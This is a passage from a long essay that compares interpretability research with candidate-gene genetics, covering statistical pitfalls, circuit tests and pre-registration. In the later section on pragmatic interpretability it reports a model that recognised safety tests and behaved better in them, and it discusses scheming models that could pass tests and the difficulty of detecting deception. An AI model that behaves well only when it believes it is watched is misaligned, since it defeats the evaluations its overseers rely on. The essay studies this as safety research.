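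Some of the standard measures are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. On two of them, at some settings, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is best. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each. On about ten of the scores, a different design came out best in each round, so a team that trained each design once and published the best one would often be reporting noise.

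### 32,491 edges at the 0.05 threshold

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if researchers count each attention head's three kinds of input separately. If a team tested every edge at p < 0.05 and none mattered for the task, about 1,625 would still come out significant, enough to make a large and entirely false circuit. Dividing 0.05 by the number of edges corrects for this and gives a threshold of about 0.0000015. Geneticists used the same kind of correction to set their genome-wide threshold.

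This calculation usually doesn't apply to patching. A geneticist has to infer whether a gene has any effect from a noisy difference between two groups of people. An interpretability researcher changes the edge directly, and the same model, prompt and patch give the same output every time, apart from tiny rounding errors. If the patch moves the logit difference by 0.3 on that prompt, that effect is not a false positive. Méloux and colleagues write that the effect of a fully specified intervention has a single right answer. But the question of where the mechanism is located does not have a single right answer, because redundant pathways may do the same job.

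Chance matters again when researchers generalise from a few prompts to a whole task, or estimate the effect of each patch with a faster method. But they can easily add more prompts, and with enough of them almost every edge may have a statistically significant effect, even if it is tiny. Researchers then have to decide how large an effect must be to count, which they can't do from a p-value. The calculation does apply when they search for correlations, for example by looking through thousands of neurons for ones that track sentiment in 300 sentences.

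There is also direct evidence that circuit searches don't pick edges at random. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* varied several search settings at once on the greater-than task. Only 464 of GPT-2 Small's edges appeared in any circuit, and 231 of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits. Random selection would have spread the choices over many more edges. A biased method could also keep returning the same edges, though, so repeated selection doesn't prove that those edges matter.

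### Patching a pathway the model doesn't use

Even an exact measurement of a patch's effect can mislead. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how patching a single direction in the activations, instead of a whole component, can create an illusion by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers for each of the France and Italy prompts. The first is +1 for France and −1 for Italy, but later layers use only the second, which is 0 for both countries. Neither number can explain why the model answers "Paris" for one prompt and "Rome" for the other.

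| | First number (unused) | Second number (used) |
|---|---|---|
| France prompt | +1 | 0 |
| Italy prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Italy prompt, with one direction patched from France | 0 | +1 |
| Italy prompt, with both numbers patched from France | +1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher looks for a direction that carries the country and tries one halfway between the two numbers. The France and Italy activations differ along this direction, so copying France's value into the Italy run adds 1 to both numbers. The second number becomes +1, a value it didn't have in either ordinary run, and the later layers respond to it. If their response happens to favour "Paris", the researcher will conclude that this direction stores the country.

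Patching both numbers exposes the mistake, because the second one stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. Testing more prompts would not help, since the patch would have the same misleading effect on every prompt of this kind. In this respect, the mistake is more like confounding by ancestry than a false positive from a small study.

### Formal tests of six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi and colleagues (2024), sets three strict tests for a circuit.

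- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on any given prompt. The researchers allowed a split of up to 60 to 40.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should have no relation to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. To learn what an unnecessary edge looks like, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured how little changed when they removed an edge from one of them. They also corrected for the number of edges they tested.

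Two of the six circuits came from transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and these behaved as the tests predicted. The other four came from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, in a small transformer | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation, in a small transformer | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 Small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
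| Greater-than, in GPT-2 Small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

When Shi and colleagues tested for minimality, they could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

The four circuits did much better against chance. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. These random circuits probably fail because they nearly always leave out something essential, so the published circuits must include most of what is essential. Removing any one of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random set of edges from the rest of the model.

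Such removal tests call for caution because their scores depend partly on what replaces the removed activations. When the researchers replaced activations with those from another prompt, removing the whole of GPT-2 Small seemed to do less damage than removing just the indirect object circuit or the greater-than circuit. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero.

A circuit passes the strict tests of equivalence and independence when they find no significant problem, so low statistical power makes passing easier. This weakness is the reverse of the usual one in candidate gene research. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits would pass. The failures are therefore more informative than the induction circuit's pass on independence.

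### Better than chance, worse than a simple rule

It is hard to say what a finding adds in most language models, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Models trained on biological data allow a better test. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. These models process genes roughly as a language model processes words. Some researchers had hoped to read the models' attention patterns as a map of which genes control which others. Biologists can check such a map by changing the activity of one gene and seeing which others respond.

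Kendiukhov ran 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests, covering four cell types and two ways of changing gene activity. Each method was scored on the probability that it ranked a gene that responded above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Attention patterns scored about 0.70, well above chance, but simple properties of each gene on its own, such as how much its activity varies between cells, scored 0.81 to 0.88. Variable genes are more likely to change no matter what a biologist does to the cell, so a method can score well without any information about which gene controls which.

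Adding the attention scores to these simple properties did not improve the predictions. Kendiukhov also found that removing the attention heads that best matched known gene regulation did not make the model's predictions worse, whereas removing 20 random heads did.

The attention patterns weren't just noise, since they matched known interactions between proteins in the early layers of the models and known gene regulation in the late layers. A paper that reported only this match, or only the score of 0.70, could have seemed convincing, and a chance baseline would not have exposed the problem. But the further claim that the patterns help to predict what happens when a gene changes failed. The models may still contain that knowledge in a form these methods cannot extract.

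### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

SAEs have faced the same kind of comparison, with a linear probe on the raw activations as a natural baseline. An SAE loses some information when it converts the activations into features, so a probe that uses those features has less information to use. It could still perform better if a few meaningful features generalise better than a mixture of everything in the activations.

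Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage in difficult conditions, such as when labelled examples are scarce or contain errors. SAE probes did not consistently beat the simpler methods. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results without them. Their post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than the preliminary ones they had posted a few months earlier. Early results in genetics often weakened in the same way, but here the same team ran the stricter comparison and published it within months.

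In the Google DeepMind work on harmful intent mentioned earlier, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used prompts unlike those in the training data. The simple baseline that beat SAEs was a linear probe, which also needed little compute. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, so the two negative results are not fully independent.

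Sam Marks, who had worked on an SAE-based method, objected that these experiments don't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that probes using an SAE's features might not generalise much better than ordinary probes, even if the SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts. An ordinary probe is hard to beat when there are good labelled examples. He thought the results counted more against the usefulness of interpretability in general for this kind of task than against SAEs in particular.

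A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept. The team also had other reasons for giving basic SAE research a lower priority. Attempts at other tasks had failed, researchers had found many technical problems with SAEs, and the few practical successes "felt pretty niche and contrived".

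Marks suggested that SAEs should be most useful when no labelled data can isolate the problem. For example, a classifier trained to predict people's professions from short biographies may learn to rely on gender if its training examples contain only male professors and female nurses. Nothing in those examples separates gender from profession. Marks and his colleagues had people pick out the SAE features that seemed to be about gender, and removing those features made such a classifier rely on gender less.

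This is a fairer test of SAEs because it uses the meaning of the features. But other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and was less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still expected that some problems would have no such shortcut. SAEBench includes a measure based on this method, but it is one of the two that Chanin advises against using.

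### A partial comeback for steering

Steering means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests how well different methods make a model bring a given concept into its answers. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, including asking for the concept in the prompt. The Golden Gate Bridge demo had no such comparison, and a prompt could also have made Claude talk about the bridge.

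Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this benchmark underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. This suggests that some of the earlier failures came from choosing the wrong features or misnaming them, and that the SAEs had learned useful features.

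Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a "partial rebuttal", which seems right. Their method nearly matches fine-tuning, which is a real improvement but doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer SAEs. The method also needs labelled examples of each concept, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that researchers wouldn't have to know in advance what they were looking for.

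## Where does the comparison with candidate genes fail?

Interpretability researchers share several habits with candidate gene researchers, but they study a very different object. They can read and change any number inside a model, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. These advantages remove some of the main causes of false findings in genetics, but they bring problems that geneticists didn't have.

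### Changing a model instead of observing people

Candidate gene researchers couldn't give volunteers the short allele of 5-HTTLPR to see whether they became depressed, so they had to compare people who already differed in many other ways. An interpretability researcher can change one activation and keep the prompt and the weights the same, so any change in the output must come from the intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the interpretability researcher's position to that of a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will.

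However, the intervention may put the model in a state it never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common methods often do this. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a dormant pathway, as in the patching illusion described earlier.

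Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this could fool a researcher. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they didn't affect the models' answers. Liu and Chen could then switch them off to check whether an intervention had worked only because of them. Some of their roughly 1.4 million interventions used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in the activations to swap between two prompts to change the answer. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", most kinds of planted pathway supplied more than half of the effect in 81 to 100% of the search's successes.

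On this task, the misleading successes tended to look more normal than the genuine ones, so checking whether the altered activation looked normal did not help. It worked better to keep later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. But this check was unreliable when each neuron was within its usual range but the combination was unusual.

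Planted pathways are a deliberately hard test. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30% on a verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction that carried the information. The ability to intervene is therefore a real advantage over candidate gene research. This advantage is weakest when a researcher optimises the intervention to produce the expected answer, because the optimisation may find a pathway the model never uses.

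*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a much stricter standard, under which an explanation counts as faithful only if developers trained the model on the kinds of altered state used to test it. Most published circuits would probably fail this standard, because developers rarely train models on patched activations.

### An exact rerun of one model

Anyone with an open model's weights can repeat an experiment on it exactly, which isn't possible with the 26-year-olds in the 2003 Dunedin study. A doubtful result therefore doesn't have to persist for years just because the original sample was unusual or the data were lost.

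But a thousand reruns still cover only one model, and results can differ between models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the running total in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

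A researcher who studied only GPT-2 would have found no sign of this, and one who studied only Llama 3 might have thought it was universal. Exact reruns would have confirmed both conclusions. The difference matters because a typical circuit paper examines a single model in depth, and many well-known circuits come from GPT-2 Small. It may also affect SAEs, since a feature that an SAE finds in one layer's output may be partly gone after the next layer.

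### Large effects and the hydra effect

A typical variant linked to depression in a GWAS has an odds ratio of about 1.04, which would raise a 50% risk to 51%. Interpretability researchers often work with much larger effects. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked models whether statements were true or false. In one version of Llama 3, replacing a single neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement cut the right answer's average lead from about 3.9 logits to 1.8, which changes the odds by a factor of roughly eight. Detecting an effect that large doesn't require hundreds of thousands of prompts, so low statistical power and the winner's curse are much less of a problem.

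The size of an intervention's effect is harder to interpret, because the rest of the model responds to the intervention. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated how much a layer added directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far the logit fell. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation may also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

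When the researchers removed a layer of attention heads, later layers partly compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more, which the researchers named the hydra effect. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the removed layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the loss. Ablation might therefore suggest that a layer contributed only 0.6 logits when it had directly added 2.

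Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Redundancy can also make a component look more important than it normally is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes components that matter little in the intact model but become important once the main circuit is removed. A researcher who removes components cumulatively may overestimate how much these backups contribute in normal use.

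Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation for much of this apparent repair. They suggest that some later components always push against the main signal, and that ablation simply removes what they were pushing against. They describe a component's contribution to the right answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in normal operation and +1 when the signal is gone. It appears to compensate for the lost signal, but the same formula, own + γλ, gives both values.

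This description fit 68 of the 81 components the team tested in four models, and 52 of those 68 pushed against the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. But the team chose components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false", and mainly used one task. Earlier researchers had concluded that self-repair probably has no single cause, and these results are too narrow to settle whether they were right.

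Large effects thus protect interpretability researchers from mistaking noise for a signal, the error that ruined most candidate gene findings. But they don't show which component is normally responsible for the behaviour.

### Failure without null results

Within a given population, a variant either is or isn't more common among people with depression, even if it takes hundreds of thousands of people to find out. By contrast, several explanations of a model may fit equally well (non-identifiability). This is partly reassuring, because two interpretability papers can disagree without either being false, as with the matrix and coset accounts of how networks combine permutations.

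Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that each model has a single underlying explanation, which is the steps by which it gets from input to output. A good explanation should match the model's activations at each step as well as its final answers. This would rule out many rival explanations that only reproduce the right outputs. It may not rule out every rival, since two different algorithms for the tiny XOR network described earlier each passed tests that intervened on the network's internal steps.

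In 2019, Border and colleagues could refute the claimed links between particular genes and depression because a false association predicts a difference that a large study won't find. But a wrong account of a circuit may keep reproducing the model's behaviour however many prompts researchers try. If interpretability went wrong in this way, there might be no comparable study to expose the error. Each team would keep getting positive results, and the literature would fill up with incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Mahale's analysis of the indirect object task produced something similar on a small scale, yielding thousands of circuits and all nine possible conclusions about them.

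### Is there a GWAS for AI models?

GWAS exposed the weak candidates because geneticists had a nearly complete list of common variants and tested them all against a trait using the same threshold. Interpretability researchers can also test every part of a small model. Wang and colleagues searched all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and automatic methods can search every connection.

But heads and neurons may be the wrong parts to list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of them respond to several unrelated things. The paper distinguishes between starting with a concept and looking for it in the model, and first dividing the model into parts and then asking what each part does. The second approach is closer to a GWAS. SAEs are the best-known attempt to find better parts, so they are arguably the field's closest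 equivalent to a GWAS.

The comparison fails on its most basic requirement, because interpretability has no shared list of features like the list of variants in genetics. Two laboratories that read the same person's DNA should find almost the same variants, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model with different seeds learn partly different features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete and universal list of what it uses. The stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues identified could be the start of such a list. An SAE can also miss concepts the model knows. Anthropic's, for example, had no features for about 40% of the London boroughs.

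*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) may be the closest thing yet to a genome-wide scan. It traced the connections of all 4,065 SAE features in one layer of a model trained on data from single cells, where earlier work had traced only 30 selected features.

| | Selected features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
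| Connections found | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Average connections per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Later layers searched | 12 | 3 |
| Cells used per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Computing time | 7.5 hours | 17.7 hours |

The table doesn't show how unusual the selected features were, so it can't establish selection bias. They have about five times as many connections as the average feature, but the earlier search covered four times as many layers. Per layer searched, the averages are about 145 connections for the selected features and 114 for the full scan, and the number of cells also differed. The table does show that a full scan of one layer in a small model is feasible. However, the scan maps connections between features, whereas a GWAS links each variant to a trait. A closer equivalent would measure how every feature affects a behaviour, and repeat this in many models.

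Geneticists could spend two decades collecting larger samples because the human genome barely changed in that time. In 2019 they could still test the variant that Lesch and colleagues described in 1996. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a detailed map of one may be out of date before other researchers have checked it. Findings about an old open model such as GPT-2 Small can accumulate because the model stays the same, but it may be too small and too unlike current models for those findings to matter much. Researchers outside Anthropic can't recheck the Golden Gate Bridge feature at all, because they never had Claude 3 Sonnet's weights.

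### Does the explanation have to be true?

One response to these problems is to judge interpretability by what it can do. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) recommends choosing a task that gives clear feedback and is related to a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. On this view, a method that works is valuable even if the explanation of why it works is wrong.

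Their main example is an Anthropic safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to work out the full mechanism, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method.

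The team also regrets how it measured progress on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 reducing the error in how SAEs reproduce a model's activations, without knowing how small that error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned much more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, and they did badly on many of them. The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal.

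A steering method may work even if its inventors misunderstand why, whereas a false link between a gene and depression has no practical use. Polygenic scores are a better genetic comparison for steering methods, because they can predict a trait to some extent without explaining it.

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. They need to know that it works "for the right reasons", especially if a model might be scheming, since a scheming model and an honest one may behave identically in tests. Gao thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing. His team trained models whose weights are mostly zero. They could explain behaviours about as complex as the indirect object task with around six neurons and attention channels, whereas the GPT-2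 circuit had needed 26 whole heads. However, these models were built to be easy to understand, and Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

The Claude example shows why the explanation matters. Nanda and colleagues think it is unlikely but possible that the direction the researchers subtracted also involved concepts related to misalignment, and that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour for that reason. If so, the 8% would measure a side effect of the method, not what Claude does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

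In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that researchers judged on practical results will stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. His example is a recent Anthropic method that uses a language model to translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic warns that the translation could describe thoughts the activations don't contain.

The two sides' arguments are closer than their slogans. Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to test explanations with predictions that could fail, and they warn against optimising too hard for a stand-in task. An explanation needs to be true if nobody can check the result without relying on it. A filter for harmful requests can be useful without a true explanation if it performs well on requests like those it will receive. But a claim that a model has no hidden plan to deceive people depends on the explanation,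 because ordinary tests may not reveal such a plan. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what pragmatists could offer in place of a guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly.

Ambitious researchers may not be able to give this guarantee either. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that it is extremely hard to prove that a model contains no circuits for deception, because researchers may have missed them. A commenter on Gao's essay says that self-repair makes even an informal version of such a proof difficult in practice.

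### Brain imaging and social psychology

Brain imaging is a better precedent than candidate genes for much of the work on probes and circuits. Researchers in both fields search thousands of measurements for a pattern and can easily find one by chance, as when a scan of a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity. Both fields also have many defensible ways to analyse the same data. In a 2020 study, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams analysed the scans the same way. Their yes-or-no answers often differed even when their underlying maps of brain activity were similar, much as two circuits can share few connections and still do the same job.

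Naming a part after what breaks when it is removed can also mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated computer chip that ran three old video games. Removing certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong from working, but calling them Donkey Kong transistors would be wrong, because they did simple calculations that weren't specific to the game. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip and could intervene on it freely, as interpretability researchers can with a model.

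Social psychology is a closer match than candidate genes for interpretability's famous demonstrations. Many of its best-known findings came from a clever experiment with a surprising result, a small sample and a memorable name. Journalists publicized them widely before other teams had repeated them with more people. The Golden Gate Bridge demo has some of the same appeal. But the comparison is partly unfair, because the demo did change what Claude wrote, whereas some famous psychological effects may never have existed. It is less clear how much one vivid example reveals about the rest of the model.

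Candidate gene research remains the best precedent for studies that start with a plausible target and look for evidence that it matters. It is a poor guide to what happens when researchers find a real effect but disagree about what it means, which is more common in interpretability. Brain imaging is a better guide to such disagreements because its researchers have had to deal with them too.

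## What can pre-registration add?

The shared genome-wide threshold gave geneticists some of the protection that pre-registration offers. Interpretability researchers have no shared standard for how large an effect or how faithful a circuit must be, so a team that wants similar protection has to set its own standards before seeing the results.

### A plan for one attention head

In the invented France and Italy example, patching one head restored 75% of the effect for one pair of prompts. Suppose the researcher now suspects that this head, number 7 in layer 12, looks up capitals in general. A plan to test this could fix the following:

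| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Head 7 in layer 12 supplies the capital of whichever country the prompt names |
| Model | One set of weights, identified by a checksum |
| Prompts | 100 new pairs of countries, in three new sentence patterns, and 100 pairs that ask for the currency instead |
| Ablation or patch | Replace the head's activation at the last token with the one from the paired prompt, and let later layers recompute |
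| Metric | The logit difference, averaged over all pairs before calculating the share of the effect restored |
| Exclusions | Drop a pair if the unpatched model gets either answer wrong. Give no verdict if this removes more than 30 pairs |
| Pass mark | At least 50% restored for capitals and at most 15% for currencies |
| Refutation | Under 25% for capitals refutes the claim, and over 15% for currencies refutes the label. From 25% to 50% for capitals is unresolved |

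The pass mark is well below 75% because the researcher noticed this head for its high score, which probably overstates its usual effect.

Suppose the logit difference for capitals averages +4 in the clean runs, −4 in the corrupt runs and +1 after the patch. The patch has restored five of the eight points, or 62.5%, so the label passes this test. For currencies, the averages are +3, −3 and 0, so the patch has restored 50% and the label fails. The researcher has to report that the head helps to retrieve capitals but isn't a capital-lookup head. Without a plan, the researcher could easily have left out the currency prompts, or called the head a "country facts head" as if that had been the hypothesis from the start.

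Some researchers already write plans like this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, has a plan for each model, with six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each. Each prediction was tested only once on the held-out data. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, adds a useful third verdict, "unscoreable", for predictions whose measurement or intervention fails its own validity check. An unscoreable prediction can't later become a pass or a failure.

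### 96% or 44%

The best evidence that planning ahead changes results comes from registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

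The 96% figure is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis had been correct, studies with the usual target of 80% power would have supported only about 80% of them. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

Pre-registration without a promise of publication seems to do much less. Another team matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 that had no pre-registration. It found no robust evidence that the pre-registered studies had fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. But they tended to have larger samples and more often included a power calculation.

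Researchers also depart from their plans, so a plan helps readers only if someone compares it with the paper. In one set of pre-registered psychology studies, more than half (14) included analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of those 14 disclosed this.

Border and colleagues' pre-registered study of depression genes probably didn't need a promise of publication, because so many researchers already cared about the answer. A team testing a new circuit can't count on that much interest. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes linking a registry to a journal that accepts null results, so researchers would know they could publish whatever they found.

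### What came of ten proposals?

Machine learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. After a small trial in computer vision, they held a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, the proceedings edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), contains 23 papers on topics from video generation to hand poses.

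In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain that they held another workshop in 2021 because machine learning rewards researchers for beating the best existing score. Researchers therefore often leave out negative results, and other groups unknowingly repeat the work. According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, researchers first submitted a proposal of up to five pages with no confirmatory experiments. If it was accepted, they had until May 2022 to run the experiments and submit a full paper.

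The workshop accepted ten proposals, but *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists only three full papers. The proposal closest to interpretability, on methods that score which parts of an input matter to a model, is not among them. The missing seven may have appeared elsewhere, or their authors may have had too little reason to finish, since the proposals didn't count as formal publications. Pre-registration at least lets readers see that seven are missing, which they can't see when researchers abandon ordinary projects.

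These workshops showed that the format can work in machine learning. Testing whether it also makes findings more reliable would require a comparison like Scheel and colleagues'. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a later project that tested a short template with machine learning researchers. The paper's conclusions are cautiously optimistic, but it calls pre-registration "no silver bullet".

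### The mouse and the cheese

An early attempt in interpretability was much less formal. In 2023, a team led by Alex Turner studied a neural network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was somewhere else.

Members of the team wrote down their predictions during the project. Before publishing the results, they also invited readers to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. They promised to publish the results even if their hunches were wrong. However, they did not fix their analysis or criteria for success in advance, as a full pre-registration would.

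Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice even after accounting for path length. The first analysis found that it did, but the two distances had a correlation of about 0.89, which makes their effects hard to separate. Peli Grietzer then did a more careful analysis with Turner and found only weak evidence for the straight-line effect. In a new batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not make the predictions any less accurate.

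The early record shows that Turner didn't invent the idea after seeing the data. A fuller plan could also have specified how to separate the two distances, for example by editing mazes so that only one of them changed. The team later tried some edits like this, with mixed results.

### Two predictions that failed

In May 2026, a researcher working with small transformers committed two sets of predictions to a public repository before training the models they were about. The hypothesis was that a transformer represents something about its input only if predicting the next token requires it.

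The first test used paths through mazes. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the goal, but not the starting square. The researcher therefore predicted that, late in a path, a probe for the starting square would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe's accuracy was 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.15, so the prediction failed.

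The researcher then weakened the hypothesis, allowing that attention might also carry parts of the input forward whether or not the model needs them, but still holding that the model computes only what it needs. The second test, on web server logs, covered both parts. As predicted, the model kept information about the size of the first request. But it also kept a running count of large responses, which it had to compute and supposedly didn't need. For this count, the probe's advantage over the untrained model was 0.29, or 0.22 after an unplanned check that adjusted for position in the sequence, both well above the limit of 0.10.

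Supporters of the 5-HTTLPR interaction also revised their hypothesis when results went against it, but they could count many different patterns as support. Here, each version of the hypothesis had to make a numerical prediction about data the researcher had not yet seen. A much narrower claim about carrying inputs forward survived, and the researcher gave it only about a 40% chance of passing the next serious test.

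### Three passes that meant little

McCann (2026) set four pass marks in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* for an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann argues that a claim missing such a mark "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

| What the test compares | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the explanation and the model | KL divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
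| Weights of the explanation and the model | Squared error below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The first result missed its mark by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported it as a miss. The other three passes are nearly worthless as evidence, as McCann acknowledges. McCann had planned to write the explanation as a separate program but instead used the trained model itself, with labels for its parts, so the weights were bound to match. The planned method of predicting the effects of patching also worked badly, and McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to match the measured effects almost exactly. The pass marks stayed the same, but these two changes made three of the tests impossible to fail.

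McCann then applied the same tests to separately trained copies of the transformer, which could fail them. All the copies failed the last three tests, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69 between predicted and measured effects. While trying to explain these failures, McCann arrived at the paper's main finding, that separately trained copies hold similar information in rotated coordinates. McCann found the same pattern in nine copies of Pythia-70m.

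### A planned result that misled

Mahale's plan for *Explanation Multiplicity*, the multiverse analysis of the indirect object task, was stricter than any of these. He time-stamped it before the main analysis and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that he couldn't present either as a surprise. He recorded every departure from the plan, its date, and whether he had already seen the result it affected.

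One of his hypotheses was that analysts' written statements about where a circuit lies would differ more than the circuits' behaviour did. The plan required a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Disagreement was 73.2% between the statements and 39.7% between the circuits' verdicts, a gap of about 33 points, so the planned test supported the hypothesis.

But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those. To see how this can happen, suppose that half the circuits are small and half are large, that the statement depends only on size, and that any two circuits give different verdicts on 30% of prompts.

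| Circuits compared | Statements differ | Verdicts differ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 0% | 30% | −30 points |
| All pairs | About 50% | 30% | About +20 points |

About half of all pairs contain one small and one large circuit, and the two always get different statements. Combining the sizes therefore turns a negative gap into a positive one.

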